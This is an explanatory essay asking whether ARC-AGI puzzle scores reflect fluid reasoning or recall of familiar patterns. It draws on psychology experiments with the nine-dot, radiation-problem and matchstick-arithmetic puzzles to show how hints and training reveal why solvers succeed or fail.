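# Do Novel-Puzzle Tests of AI Measure Fluid Reasoning or the Recall of Familiar Patterns?

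## What novel-puzzle tests are and what a high score is taken to show

A novel-puzzle test uses items that its designers intend to be new to the test taker, so that no memorized answer fits. The best-known such tests for AI are the ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) series. The series began with François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which presented a theory of intelligence and a collection of coloured-grid puzzles to measure it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions around the puzzles, has since released ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static grids with small interactive environments.

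Researchers and journalists commonly read a high score on these tests as evidence of fluid reasoning, the ability to work out a rule or method for a problem when one doesn't already have one. The rival explanation is prior matching, in which the solver recognises the puzzle as a case of something it already knows and applies the known answer or method. If a system works out new rules, there is some reason to expect it to cope with problems that nobody prepared it for, whereas if it relies on matching, its success should extend only about as far as the cases it knows. The score alone doesn't show where that limit is.

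The scores are now high. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for Anthropic's model of that name. People draw strong conclusions from such results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, a news report on the same model's ARC-AGI-3 result, described the test as a benchmark “designed to measure real intelligence” and relayed the ARC Prize team's view that stronger logical reasoning explained the model's lead. That explanation may well be right, but it is a claim about how the model reached its answers, and the grid-puzzle scores measure only whether the answers are correct.

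### The format of an ARC task

An ARC task consists of a few example pairs of grids and at least one test input shown without its output. Each pair shows an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a task usually has two to five pairs. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with each cell in one of ten colours. The test taker has to infer the rule from the pairs, apply it to each test input and build the output from scratch, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell. The test taker doesn't have to state the rule, but one wrong cell fails the task. The score is the share of tasks solved.

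Here is a small task made up for illustration. R stands for a red cell, B for a blue one and a dot for an empty one.

```
          Example 1      Example 2      Test

Input     R R . . .      . . . B .      B . . . .
          R R . . B      . R . . .      . . R R R
          . . . . .      . R R . .      . . . . .

Output    R R . . .      . . . . .          ?
          R R . . .      . R . . .
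          . . . . .      . R R . .
```

Suppose the designer's intended rule was "erase the smaller shape". An unintended rule, "erase whatever is blue", also fits both examples, but only because the designer happened to make the smaller shape blue each time. On the test grid, both rules leave only the red bar, so both earn full marks, and an examiner who sees only the output cannot tell which one the solver used.

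If the designer swaps the two colours in the test grid, the rules give different answers, since the size rule leaves a blue bar and the colour rule leaves a single red cell. Some doubt remains, because “erase any shape of one cell” also fits everything so far. To distinguish that rule from the size rule, the designer would need a grid with, say, a shape of three cells beside a shape of two.

Chollet originally allowed three tries at each ARC test grid, partly because a task might be slightly ambiguous. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, gives the current number as two. Extra tries help a solver whose first guess followed a reasonable but wrong rule, but they don't show which rule produced a right answer.

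### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet built the test because he objected to measuring progress in AI by skill at particular tasks. He argued that skill at chess is decent evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have learned the game using general abilities that also help with learning other things. It is poor evidence in a machine, because developers can write their own knowledge into the system or train it on practically unlimited data, and a human learner has neither option. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores an enormous number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it returns the move stored for the most similar old one. With enough data the table plays well, but it has learned nothing that would help with another game.

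This complaint follows Raymond Cattell's older distinction in psychology between fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up through learning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) illustrate the difference in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* with a puzzle about dots joined by lines. The puzzle is to decide whether the dots can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A theorem says this is possible exactly when the figure contains no loop with an odd number of lines. Someone who knows the theorem can spot such a loop and answer at once, while someone who doesn't has to reason their way to the same answer.

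Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For a single task the definition comes, schematically, to

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over a range of tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each. He measures the last three parts by the length of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task well enough, H(S) its length, and H(S | X) the length of the shortest program that produces S when X comes free of charge. Then:

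- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts: [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] ÷ H(S). A system with the whole solution built in scores 1.
- Experience is the relevant new information that practice supplies. At each step it is H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data), and one adds up the steps and divides by H(S). Repeating what the system has already absorbed adds nothing.
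- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still to write after practice. If T is the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples, it is H(S | T, system at the start) ÷ H(S). It is zero when the simplest rule that fits the examples also works afterwards.

One idea in Chollet's paper is that the simplest rule that fits a few examples can fail on a new one. For example, a learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true above zero", but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored the first two numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The simplest rule can also fail this way in a grid task.

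An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved, not a value calculated from this formula. The design is supposed to hold the formula's other quantities steady: a handful of examples limits experience within the task, and a short list of permitted knowledge limits priors. Chollet said that nobody had quantified the tasks' generalisation difficulty, which he counted among ARC's weaknesses. He also wrote that evaluators should not use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. A language model trained on a vast body of text may breach that condition, to an extent that depends on how much of the text is relevant to grid puzzles, since his measure of priors counts only relevant information.

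The permitted knowledge comes from the theory of core knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others proposed as an account of what humans know at birth or very soon after. It has four parts, and Chollet drew on all of them:

| Core knowledge | How it can appear in a grid |
|---|---|
| Objects and simple physics | A shape slides until it touches another |
| Agents and goals | A line turns at obstacles to reach a target efficiently |
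| Small numbers | The solver picks the shape that appears most often |
| Geometry and topology | The solver completes a symmetrical pattern |

ARC excludes words, arrows and pictures of real things because people have to learn what they mean. The aim is a fair comparison between people and machines. Chollet acknowledged that science has not settled which knowledge is innate, and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

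The puzzles must also be new to the system's developers, not only to the system. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. According to Chollet, Evans had worked out the abstract form of the problems himself and written the solution into the program, so any intelligence involved was his. Chollet argues that a test should look for "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. For this reason, 200 of the test's original 1,000 tasks were kept secret. Most tasks were also written by hand, because a developer who reverse-engineered a puzzle-generating program could solve everything it produced.

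### Terms from the study of problem solving

Psychologists have terms for how people solve problems, and these apply to both readings of a puzzle score. A *schema* is a stored general pattern for a type of problem, together with a method for solving it. For example, a pupil who reads about two trains approaching each other may immediately add their speeds. *Prior matching* is treating a new problem as a familiar one, as when the same pupil treats two cyclists riding towards each other like the two trains. This is a legitimate way to solve problems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call sound shortcuts invaluable in practice, and object to them only when an examiner wants to measure reasoning ability but measures stored knowledge instead.

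A solver reaches an *impasse* when they have run out of moves that seem worth trying. For example, a solver given the crossword clue “Flower of London” (six letters) may get stuck after going through every bloom they can name. *Restructuring* is a change in how the solver represents the problem, which makes new moves available. Here, the solver could read “flower” as something that flows and reach the answer, Thames. *Mental set*, or the Einstellung effect, is the tendency to keep using a familiar method where it does not fit or a simpler one would do. After solving ten anagrams, a solver may keep rearranging letters when the answer to the eleventh clue is a plain synonym.

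The crossword also shows how hard it is to tell these processes apart from outside, because a beginner and a veteran write the same answer. The beginner may have to look at the clue in a new way to reach “Thames”, while the veteran has met the river trick many times and recognises it.

*Performance* is the score a test taker gets, and *competence* is the general ability that people take the score to show. A test taker can have either without the other. A pupil can get the right answer because two arithmetic mistakes cancel out, and a solver who understands an ARC rule perfectly gets no credit after miscolouring one cell.

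### From a score to an ability

The argument that leads from a high score to fluid reasoning has four premises, seldom written out together:

1. Newness: the puzzles are new to the solver.
2. No recall: a solver cannot get the answer to a new puzzle from memory.
3. Discovery: a solver that succeeds has therefore discovered the rule.
4. Generality: discovering rules in puzzles shows a general ability.

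Evidence against any of these premises weakens the argument but doesn't prove its conclusion false. For example, a model might have seen half the test in training and still be an excellent reasoner.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the interactive version, states the first two premises in one sentence about the original puzzles: each task is unique, “which rules out memorization”. But whether a puzzle is new depends on what the solver has seen before, and a thousand puzzles can all differ from one another and still all be in the training data. Newness also comes in degrees. Chollet distinguishes local generalisation (an unseen photograph of a cat, for a program trained on cat photographs), broad generalisation (making coffee in a strange kitchen) and extreme generalisation, where a task shares only abstract features with anything the solver has met. Finding test puzzles or near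 copies of them in a model's training data would count against newness, as would signs that a hidden set has leaked. Chollet and colleagues describe how a set can leak slowly. Every published score on the same secret puzzles gives developers a little information about them, and over many rounds of adjustment their systems can come to fit those puzzles.

A solver can still draw on memory when a puzzle is entirely new. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a different reasoning benchmark, argues that memorisation cannot solve ARC tasks because the solver never receives the rules. This is a good argument against stored answers but a weaker one against stored methods, since a solver may already hold a schema such as "loose shapes fall until something stops them" and need only notice that it applies. A solver may also have format familiarity, meaning experience with a test's style, encoding and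 typical rules, without having seen the test items. ARC's designers permit this and publish a set of training tasks that developers may use. Chollet did not expect practice on that set to improve people's scores, but said this would need to be checked. To test the premise that solvers do not rely on recall, a researcher could see whether practice on other grid puzzles raises a score sharply, or whether rewriting the same puzzles in unfamiliar symbols lowers it. Changing the symbols leaves the rule unchanged, so a solver that had worked it out from the examples should lose little.

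ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the foundation's own description of its tests, states that restricting the tests to core knowledge forces the test taker to show genuine problem-solving ability. The red and blue shapes above are a reason for caution about discovery, because a solver can succeed there with a rule the designer never thought of. The solver has still discovered a rule, but one tied to an accident of colour will not carry over to the next grid. The score doesn't show which rule the solver used, so researchers can ask it to state its rule, or supply further grids on which the intended and unintended rules give different outputs. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a solver that produces the right grid has also acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related applications. If solvers often produced the right grid but could not reuse the rule, this would cast serious doubt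 on the discovery premise.

The claim of generality matters most and had the least evidence at the start. Chollet argued by analogy with people, whose scores on similar-looking intelligence tests predict success across a wide range of mental tasks. He called his claims for ARC “highly speculative” and listed among its weaknesses the lack of evidence that scores predict performance on anything else. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who offer a rival benchmark based on logical proofs, object that nobody has yet shown that ARC performance correlates with fluid intelligence. They point out that tests that look alike can still draw on different things, such as visual search, working memory or familiarity with the format. A strong correlation among people would answer this objection for people but not for machines. As Chollet himself says of chess, a test can be a good sign of general ability in humans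 because of how humans acquire the skill, and machines may acquire it differently.

A brute-force search program can try combinations of stored operations (rotate, recolour, copy) until one reproduces all the examples. The rule it finds may well be the intended one, but Chollet and colleagues regard this method as no sign of progress towards general intelligence. If such programs did well on a puzzle set, a high score on that set would be weak evidence of general intelligence, even if it showed that the solver could discover rules.

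*Watson & Holmes* raises the question of whether results on such narrow, abstract tasks carry over to broader reasoning. *GIM* (2026), which presents tests that mix reasoning with knowledge, cites the psychologist John Carroll's statistical analyses of mental abilities to support the view that real-world intellectual performance depends on fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge working together. On that view, even a perfect measure of fluid reasoning would predict only part of what a system can do. The most direct evidence against generality would be a system that solves the grids but fails on other problems that are just as new to it and need no special knowledge.

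## The nine-dot problem: what hints reveal about why people get stuck

Psychologists also want to know why people solve a problem or fail to, and hints are one of their main tools. They give some people a hint, give others nothing or something irrelevant, and compare how many succeed. Researchers have run such experiments for more than half a century on the nine-dot problem, which the psychologist N. R. F. Maier described in 1930, and they still disagree about why it is so hard.

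### The puzzle and its solution

Nine dots form a square, in three rows of three. The solver has to draw four connected straight lines through all of them without lifting the pen or retracing a line. In the diagram below, numbers mark the dots, and X and Y mark blank spots just outside the square.

```
1   2   3   X

4   5   6

7   8   9

Y
```

1Cademy's *Solution to the Nine Dots Puzzle* gives the four lines in order:

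1. From 1, go right through 2 and 3 to X.
2. From X, go diagonally down through 6 and 8 to Y.
3. From Y, go straight up through 7 and 4 to 1.
4. From 1, go diagonally down through 5 to 9.

The finished drawing looks like an arrow, and two of its three turns fall on blank paper. Drawing it takes no special skill, yet *Training for Insight* (Kershaw and Ohlsson, 2001) reports that fewer than 5% of college students solve the puzzle in a few minutes. *The Remnants of Insight* (Ormerod, Fioratou and colleagues, 2006) revisits two experiments in which nearly 200 people new to the puzzle had ten attempts each, and none solved it.

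Psychologists call the nine-dot problem an insight problem. In Kershaw and Ohlsson's account, such a problem brings to mind knowledge that seems relevant but isn't. The nine dots resemble a children's dot-to-dot picture, where every line runs from one dot to the next, so prior matching leads the solver astray. To get unstuck, the solver has to drop the assumption that every line must end on a dot, which isn't in the instructions. Psychologists call this constraint relaxation, a form of restructuring.

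### Four explanations and the hints they favour

The explanations differ over what keeps people from trying the right lines, so they also differ over which hint should help.

The oldest explanation comes from the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people perceive separate things as wholes. Martin Scheerer argued in 1963 that people see the dots as a square and treat its edge as a boundary. If he was right, people should do better if they are told they may cross the edge, if they practise crossing it, or if the dots are rearranged so that they no longer look like a square.

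Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba argued in 1981 that people got stuck because they had plenty of experience with dot-to-dot pictures and none with puzzles like this one. If so, telling solvers they can draw outside the square should help little, because they still won't know where to draw the lines. Specific information about the solution should help more.

Kershaw and Ohlsson proposed that people are willing to draw a line past the edge of the grid but reluctant to turn where there is no dot. They also suspected that people avoid crossing lines because they expect the four lines to form an outline. On this view, people need practice in turning where there is no dot.

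James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle offered a theory in 2001 that relies on how people search. It has four principles:

1. People draw each line through as many dots as they can.
2. They judge a line by comparing the number of dots it picks up with the dots and lines that remain.
3. They look ahead by one to four lines at most.
4. When every line they can foresee falls short, they consider, with some probability, lines that leave the figure.

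In *Modelling insight*, Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues count a line as satisfactory if it covers at least as many dots as the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. At the start this is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25, and a line through 1, 2 and 3 covers three. Six dots and three lines remain, so the next line must cover two dots, which it does by going down through 6 and 9. A third line, going left through 8 and 7, also covers the required two. That leaves dots 4 and 5 and one line, but no straight line from 7 passes through both. Every line met the standard until the last one, so a solver who looks only a line or two ahead gets no early warning and can go on trying other routes inside the square. Anything that makes the ordinary approach fail sooner should help.

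### Why leaving the square is not enough

Telling people they could leave the square was a weak hint. In experiments from 1969 and 1981 that Kershaw and Ohlsson review, it worked only when the experimenters also gave away part of the solution, such as the starting point or the first line. When Weisberg and Alba gave people the first line and told them to go outside the dots, 62% succeeded, as Kershaw (2004) notes in *Key Actions in Insight Problems*. Scheerer's other two predictions were better supported, since breaking up the square and practice in extending lines both helped.

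A defender of Scheerer could reply that a spoken instruction may not undo an unconscious habit of perception. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*, allow for this possibility but point out that Weisberg and Alba's participants often failed even after drawing lines outside the square. Kershaw found the same pattern on a larger scale. She trained 120 people, gave them the first line, and asked each to solve the nine-dot problem or one of three similar puzzles that also required a turn on blank paper. Although 83% drew lines outside the dots, only 47% solved their puzzle.

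Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001), in *When insight just won't come*, also found that performance barely improved when they put shading in the shape of the solution behind the dots. Telling people that the shading was relevant improved performance modestly, but the gain could have been due to chance. In another experiment, people practised producing the correct shape in closely related puzzles, but their success rate on the nine-dot problem stayed near zero.

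One reason may be that a successful hint creates a new difficulty. In *Insight and search in Katona's Five-Square problem*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich argue that once people accept that lines can end anywhere on the paper, they face an almost infinite number of possible lines. They tested the idea on a puzzle in which 16 sticks form five squares and the solver must move three sticks to leave four. Showing people only a stick to move, or only a place to put one, made no significant difference, but showing them both did. In the two groups that eventually received both hints, 28 of 41 and 31 of 42 people solved the puzzle, compared with 18 of 42 without hints. The two hints together gave away one of the three moves, so some of the gain came from having fewer moves left to find.

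Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2014), in *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, gave people increasingly detailed hints for the nine-dot problem. One group saw a possible route, another also saw the dot where lines meet, and a third saw the turning points in blank space as well. People with hints solved the problem more often than people without them, and changed how they saw it sooner.

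### Training and its limits

Kershaw and Ohlsson tested their idea about blank turning points by training people on other puzzles first. They divided 90 students into three groups of 30. The facilitating group did 12 short dot exercises, half requiring a turn on blank paper and half requiring lines to cross. The hindering group did 12 exercises in which every turn fell on a dot and no lines crossed. The third group had no training. Everyone then had four minutes to work on a variant of the nine-dot problem that required a turn on blank paper.

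The solution rate was 63% after facilitating training, 27% after hindering training and 37% after no training. The facilitating training clearly helped. The gap between the hindering group and the untrained group was small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that practicing the wrong habit lowered the solution rate. Kershaw and Ohlsson suggest that the habit may already have been too strong for a few exercises to strengthen it.

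Within the facilitating group, 19 people got at least half the exercises right, and 17 of them (89%) went on to solve the target puzzle. Only 2 of the other 11 did (18%). Those who did well in the exercises may have been better at dot puzzles from the start, so the training may not explain this difference. The comparison between the three groups is safer evidence of the training's effect because it doesn't depend on who did well in the exercises.

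The gains were much smaller on the original nine-dot problem. In *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne found that 12 of 80 people solved it after practising turns on blank paper, compared with 1 of 80 after practising turns on dots. Similarly, 7 of 60 people solved it after learning the solution's shape, compared with 1 of 60 after learning an irrelevant shape. When the researchers combined both kinds of training, explained what each was for and showed people the correct answers to the exercises, 40% solved the problem.

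Kershaw and colleagues conclude that the puzzle contains several obstacles, and that removing one leaves the others in place. A hint can therefore seem ineffective even when it removes a real obstacle. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are three independent obstacles and one person in five gets past each of them unaided. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, solve the puzzle without hints. A hint that completely removes one obstacle raises the rate only to 4%, and a second hint that removes another raises it to 20%.

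The perceived square seems to be one of these obstacles. Kershaw and colleagues told the people in their combined training that they would have to draw lines outside the dots, yet 12 of the 30 who then tried the nine-dot problem stayed inside. Another 30 trained people tried a version with the top row shifted one place to the right, which doesn't look like a square but has the same solution shape and the same number of turns away from the dots. Only two of them stayed inside. Scheerer was probably right that the square holds people back, but the hint experiments show that it isn't the only difficulty.

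### Testing the progress check

The strongest evidence for MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle's theory comes from experiments in which they gave everyone the first line of the solution. Some people got the horizontal line from 1 to X, which leaves the square and ends at a blank turning point. Others got the diagonal through 1, 5 and 9, which stays inside the square. The diagonal led to more solutions, by 47% to 28% in one experiment and 65% to 43% in another, as Ormerod and colleagues report. If the main obstacle were the square or the blank turning points, the horizontal line should have been the better hint.

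The progress check could explain this. After the diagonal, six dots and three lines remain, so each line must cover two new dots on average. A line along the top does, but no line from dot 3 then covers more than one. The solver falls short at the third line, one earlier than in the example above, and has reason to look for other kinds of line sooner. More simply, the diagonal may have helped because it supplied a less obvious part of the solution, since many people would probably draw the top row without help.

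A later experiment avoided this ambiguity by changing the number of lines. The nine dots can also be joined with only three lines, because dots have width and a long, slightly slanted line can pass through all three dots in a row. The turns in this solution are very sharp and far out on blank paper, so anyone who dislikes such turns should find it harder. Ormerod and colleagues found in 2022 that 24 of 69 people solved the three-line version, compared with 9 of 67 for the usual one. They explain the difference by arguing that the ordinary approach to the three-line version fails almost at once. After a first line through three dots, the other two lines must each pick up three more, which no ordinary line can do. The researchers admit that asking for three lines may also encourage people to see three rows instead of a square.

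Ormerod and colleagues also suggest that stuck solvers can get new ideas by comparing two failed attempts. They may notice that the lines differ in length and angle, and then start to vary both on purpose. Such solvers would be working out a method during the puzzle, as the definition of fluid reasoning requires. The experiment supports this account only indirectly, because it measured how many people succeeded and not what they noticed.

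*Modelling insight* turns the progress theory into a computer simulation. The program picks the line that covers the most dots, checks it against the standard and, when it runs out of satisfactory lines, uses the properties of its earlier lines to find new places to draw. It solved the puzzle in fewer than 5% of runs, much like people, and it needed fewer runs when it started with the inside diagonal than with the outside line. The simulation has no memories of dot-to-dot pictures, so such memories aren't needed to make the puzzle hard. But its designers built it to draw only between dots at first. That restriction has much the same effect as the reluctance to turn on blank paper, and the simulation doesn't explain why people would have it. According to Ormerod and colleagues, most researchers now think that a full explanation needs both knowledge and search strategy.

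### When people have already seen the solution

Weisberg and Alba found that many people could not solve a puzzle even after they had seen the solution and the puzzle was no longer new to them. Five of 12 people failed after five months, and 8 of 23 failed after only a week.

Ormerod and colleagues examined the drawings of 33 people who said they had met the problem before. Seventeen solved it within two attempts, but 11 failed all ten. Of the 16 who didn't solve it within two attempts, 13 drew lines outside the square at some point, and many alternated between these and ordinary attempts inside it. They seemed to remember the idea of leaving the square without being able to rebuild the solution from it, whereas Weisberg and Alba thought that people who failed had forgotten the idea. Some of those who failed may have seen the puzzle without learning the answer, which would make their failures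 less surprising.

Other solutions are easier to remember. In the eight-coin problem, the solver has to rearrange coins so that each touches exactly three others, and the solution is to stack them. People who had solved it or seen the solution could solve it again months later. Ormerod and colleagues suggest that "stack the coins" is a single idea that people can act on directly, while the nine-dot solution also depends on where to start, which way to go and where to turn.

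People can also remember the steps of a solution without the idea behind them. Ormerod and colleagues gave people a puzzle about joining short chains into a necklace at minimum cost, which requires taking one chain completely apart and using its links as connectors. After seeing the solution, all 44 people could repeat it. Yet 33 of them failed when the chains had different lengths, and eight of those removed three links from a longer chain, the same number the old solution required. People who rely on recall can thus get a perfect score on a familiar puzzle and fail on a similar one. They can also fail on the familiar puzzle itself, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the puzzle was new to them.

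### Hints as diagnosis, and the objection that they change the task

If a hint removes one particular obstacle and more people or machines then solve the puzzle, that obstacle was probably holding some of them back. A hint that fails is weaker evidence that the obstacle didn't matter, because the solver may have been unable to use the hint or may have met another obstacle later.

A hint can help people solve the puzzle and still mislead researchers about why they were stuck. Chronicle and colleagues acknowledge critics' objection that the methods used in nine-dot experiments change what the task requires. A solver who is given the line from 1 to X has only six dots left to connect with three lines, and the given line already ends at one of the two turning points where there is no dot. More people may succeed simply because the puzzle has become smaller.

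*Facilitation in variants of the nine-dot problem* (Ormerod, Chronicle and MacGregor, 1997) shows how large such an effect can be. The researchers printed two extra dots at the turning points and required people to connect those as well. Half the participants solved this version on their first attempt and 93% within ten, while nobody solved the nine-dot version. When the extra dots were only open circles that people didn't have to connect, 33% succeeded within five attempts. Both versions marked the same points and had the same solution, so much of the benefit came from the new requirement, which turned the puzzle into an ordinary dot-to-dot exercise. The open circles still seem to have helped without changing the requirements, although they did show people where to turn.

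Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the hint out of the puzzle. In *Effects of subliminal hints on insight problem solving*, Hattori, Sloman and Orita (2013) tested 509 people on the nine-dot problem and another insight problem. Half of them first watched a one-minute film that contained a subliminal hint. Solution rates rose among people who didn't recognise the hint. They had the same task as everyone else and didn't sense that they had received help, so a change in the instructions can't explain the effect. However, the film still gave them information about the solution.

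Training on different puzzles tells us more, because everyone then attempts the same target puzzle and nobody is given any of its lines. If the comparison group practises just as long on exercises that lack the crucial move, a general benefit from practice can't explain the difference. The result for turns on blank paper, 12 of 80 against 1 of 80, came from such a comparison. The effect is smaller than the 62% that followed from giving people the first line and telling them to leave the square, but it is better evidence about what had been stopping them.

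## The radiation and matchstick problems: having a solution and thinking to use it

People can fail a puzzle because they don't know a method that would solve it, or because they know one and don't think of using it. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to control what people know before they start. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) taught people a solution through a story about a war, then gave them a medical problem with the same structure.

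### The tumour and the fortress

The radiation problem comes from the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. How can a doctor use rays to destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue?

One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour at once from different directions, so that they add up to a destructive dose only where they meet. Only two of the 42 people Duncker tested thought of this, both after prompting. Far more suggested sending a strong ray down the oesophagus, or cutting a path for it, although the problem rules out an operation. Duncker got more converging solutions when he wrote "particles" instead of "rays", presumably because people find it easier to imagine dividing particles.

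In Gick and Holyoak's story, a general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all of them are mined. Small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays.

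In one experiment, people memorised this story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a memory test, and then tried the radiation problem. The researchers told half the people that one of the stories might contain a hint. The table compares both groups with people in another of the experiments who read no story.

| What people had | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | 4 of 50 (8%) |
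| The story, but no hint to use it | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| The story and a hint to use it | 11 of 12 (92%) |

The two groups that read the story remembered it equally well, recalling an average of about 32 and 34 of its 43 details, so forgetting can't explain the gap between them. The 20% may be too high, since two of the three people it counts gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. The 92% comes from a very small group. In a larger experiment, where people could reread the story and knew they should use it, 76% of 47 people succeeded.

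### Three ways to fail

Another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments followed the same people through both stages. Seventeen people memorised only the fortress story and then tried the radiation problem, first without a hint and then with one. Seven found the converging rays unprompted, six more found them after the hint, and four never did. Together with the people who read no story, these results separate three things that a single score runs together:

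- **Lacking a schema.** People who had never met the idea of converging forces had to invent it, and few did.
- **Having one without retrieving it.** Six people could use the story as soon as someone pointed to it, but had not thought of it themselves.
- **Applying it.** Four people failed even when they knew that the story was relevant, so noticing it was not their only difficulty.

A schema is a general pattern, so someone who has read one story has an example but not yet a schema. Giving people a single example is still enough to show that retrieving a solution and applying it are separate steps. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe comparing people with and without a hint as a standard way to study retrieval.

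A hint of this kind makes retrieval unusually easy. Someone who has just memorised three stories can try each in turn, as Gick and Holyoak point out, but nobody can do that with everything they have learned. Success after a hint shows that a person can apply the idea, but it is little evidence of whether they would have remembered it unaided.

Gick and Holyoak tested whether people already stuck on a problem would be more alert to useful information. They had 20 people work on the radiation problem for ten minutes before reading the story. Only seven found the converging rays when they returned to the problem, about the same proportion as among people who had read the story first.

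Applying a story from a distant subject also takes some work. An army is made up of separate soldiers, but a ray doesn't come in pieces, so the solver may have to think of using several machines. When Gick and Holyoak made the general's problem less like the doctor's but kept the same solution, success fell from 76% to 49%, even though people knew they should use the story. Using the fortress story counts as prior matching, but adapting its method takes some reasoning, and more when the two problems look less alike, so there is no sharp line between fluid reasoning and prior matching.

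Matching can also mislead. Of ten people who read a version in which the general dug a tunnel under the mines, eight proposed operating on the patient or inserting a tube, although the problem forbids operating. Five of ten people who had read no story proposed the same. These groups were small, but a larger experiment found a related drawback. People who had read the original fortress story proposed an average of 1.2 solutions besides the converging rays, compared with 2.1 for people who had read no story. Having one promising method in mind seems to have made them search less for others, much as in mental set.

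### Comparing two stories

In 1983 Gick and Holyoak tried to give people a schema rather than just an example. People read the fortress story and a story about a fire chief who has a circle of firefighters throw many buckets of water on a blaze at once. They then described how the two stories were alike. They solved the radiation problem more often than people who had read only one relevant story, both before and after a hint. Those whose descriptions captured the shared idea did best.

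This left open whether hearing a second story helped or comparing the two did. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, gave two groups of 19 students the same two stories and asked only one group to compare them. Before any hint, 47% of those who compared the stories solved the radiation problem, against 16% of those who didn't. After a hint, the totals were 68% and 74% respectively. Both groups could apply the idea about equally well, so comparing the stories mainly helped people think of it. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to get people to apply a structure to new problems, and say it works by making the common structure stand out.

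The benefit was fragile. In a second experiment, people spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem. Only 11% of those who had compared the stories then solved it unprompted, about the rate expected of people who hadn't read them. After a hint, the total rose to 71%. When the gap was a week and the second session took place in another room, 7% solved it before the hint and 47% had solved it after. An earlier study by Rachel Spencer and Robert Weisberg had also found almost no unprompted transfer after a change of setting. There, a new experimenter presented the problem, and Needham and Begg (1991) note that the ink and typeface also differed.

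Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got more unprompted transfer after a week's delay. They used three stories, asked detailed questions about the features that mattered, and reworded the radiation problem to bring out what it shared with the stories. People can therefore carry a method into a new setting, but they may need much better preparation than one or two examples. A test taker who fails may also know a suitable method but not connect it with a test that looks nothing like the situation in which they learned it.

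### Matchstick arithmetic

People struggle with the radiation problem because they don't think of useful knowledge they already have. Matchstick arithmetic is hard for the opposite reason. The solver sees a false equation in Roman numerals, laid out in matchsticks, and has to make it true by moving one stick. Some of the rules for equations that people learn at school come to mind too easily and make the solution harder to find.

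Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) used these problems in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* to study how people get out of an impasse. They proposed two kinds of restructuring: constraint relaxation, which the nine-dot problem also calls for, and chunk decomposition, in which the solver breaks a familiar pattern into parts. The table gives an example of each main kind of problem.

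| What the solver must do | False equation | Solution | The stick that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a number | IV = III + III | VI = III + III | The I goes from the left of the V to its right |
| Change an operator | I = II + II | I = III − II | The upright of the plus sign joins a II |
| Accept an unusual form of equation | III = III + III | III = III = III | The upright of the plus sign lies flat, making an equals sign |
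| Break up a tight chunk | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | One stroke of the X shifts, making a V |

The first three rows differ in the constraint the solver must relax. *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra* explains that the first constraint concerns single numerals, the second concerns terms such as III − II, and the third concerns the structure of the whole equation. The theory predicts that a constraint is harder to relax when relaxing it changes more of how the solver sees the problem, so people should find the first row easiest and the third hardest.

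The last row tests the other mechanism. IV is a loose chunk because people readily see an I and a V in it. X is a tight chunk because it divides only into two slanted strokes that mean nothing by themselves. The first and last equations both require changing a number and have the same solution, but the last should be harder. *Decomposing a Chunk into Its Elements and Reorganizing Them* argues that the solver must also see that the two separated strokes can form a V, a step this account leaves out.

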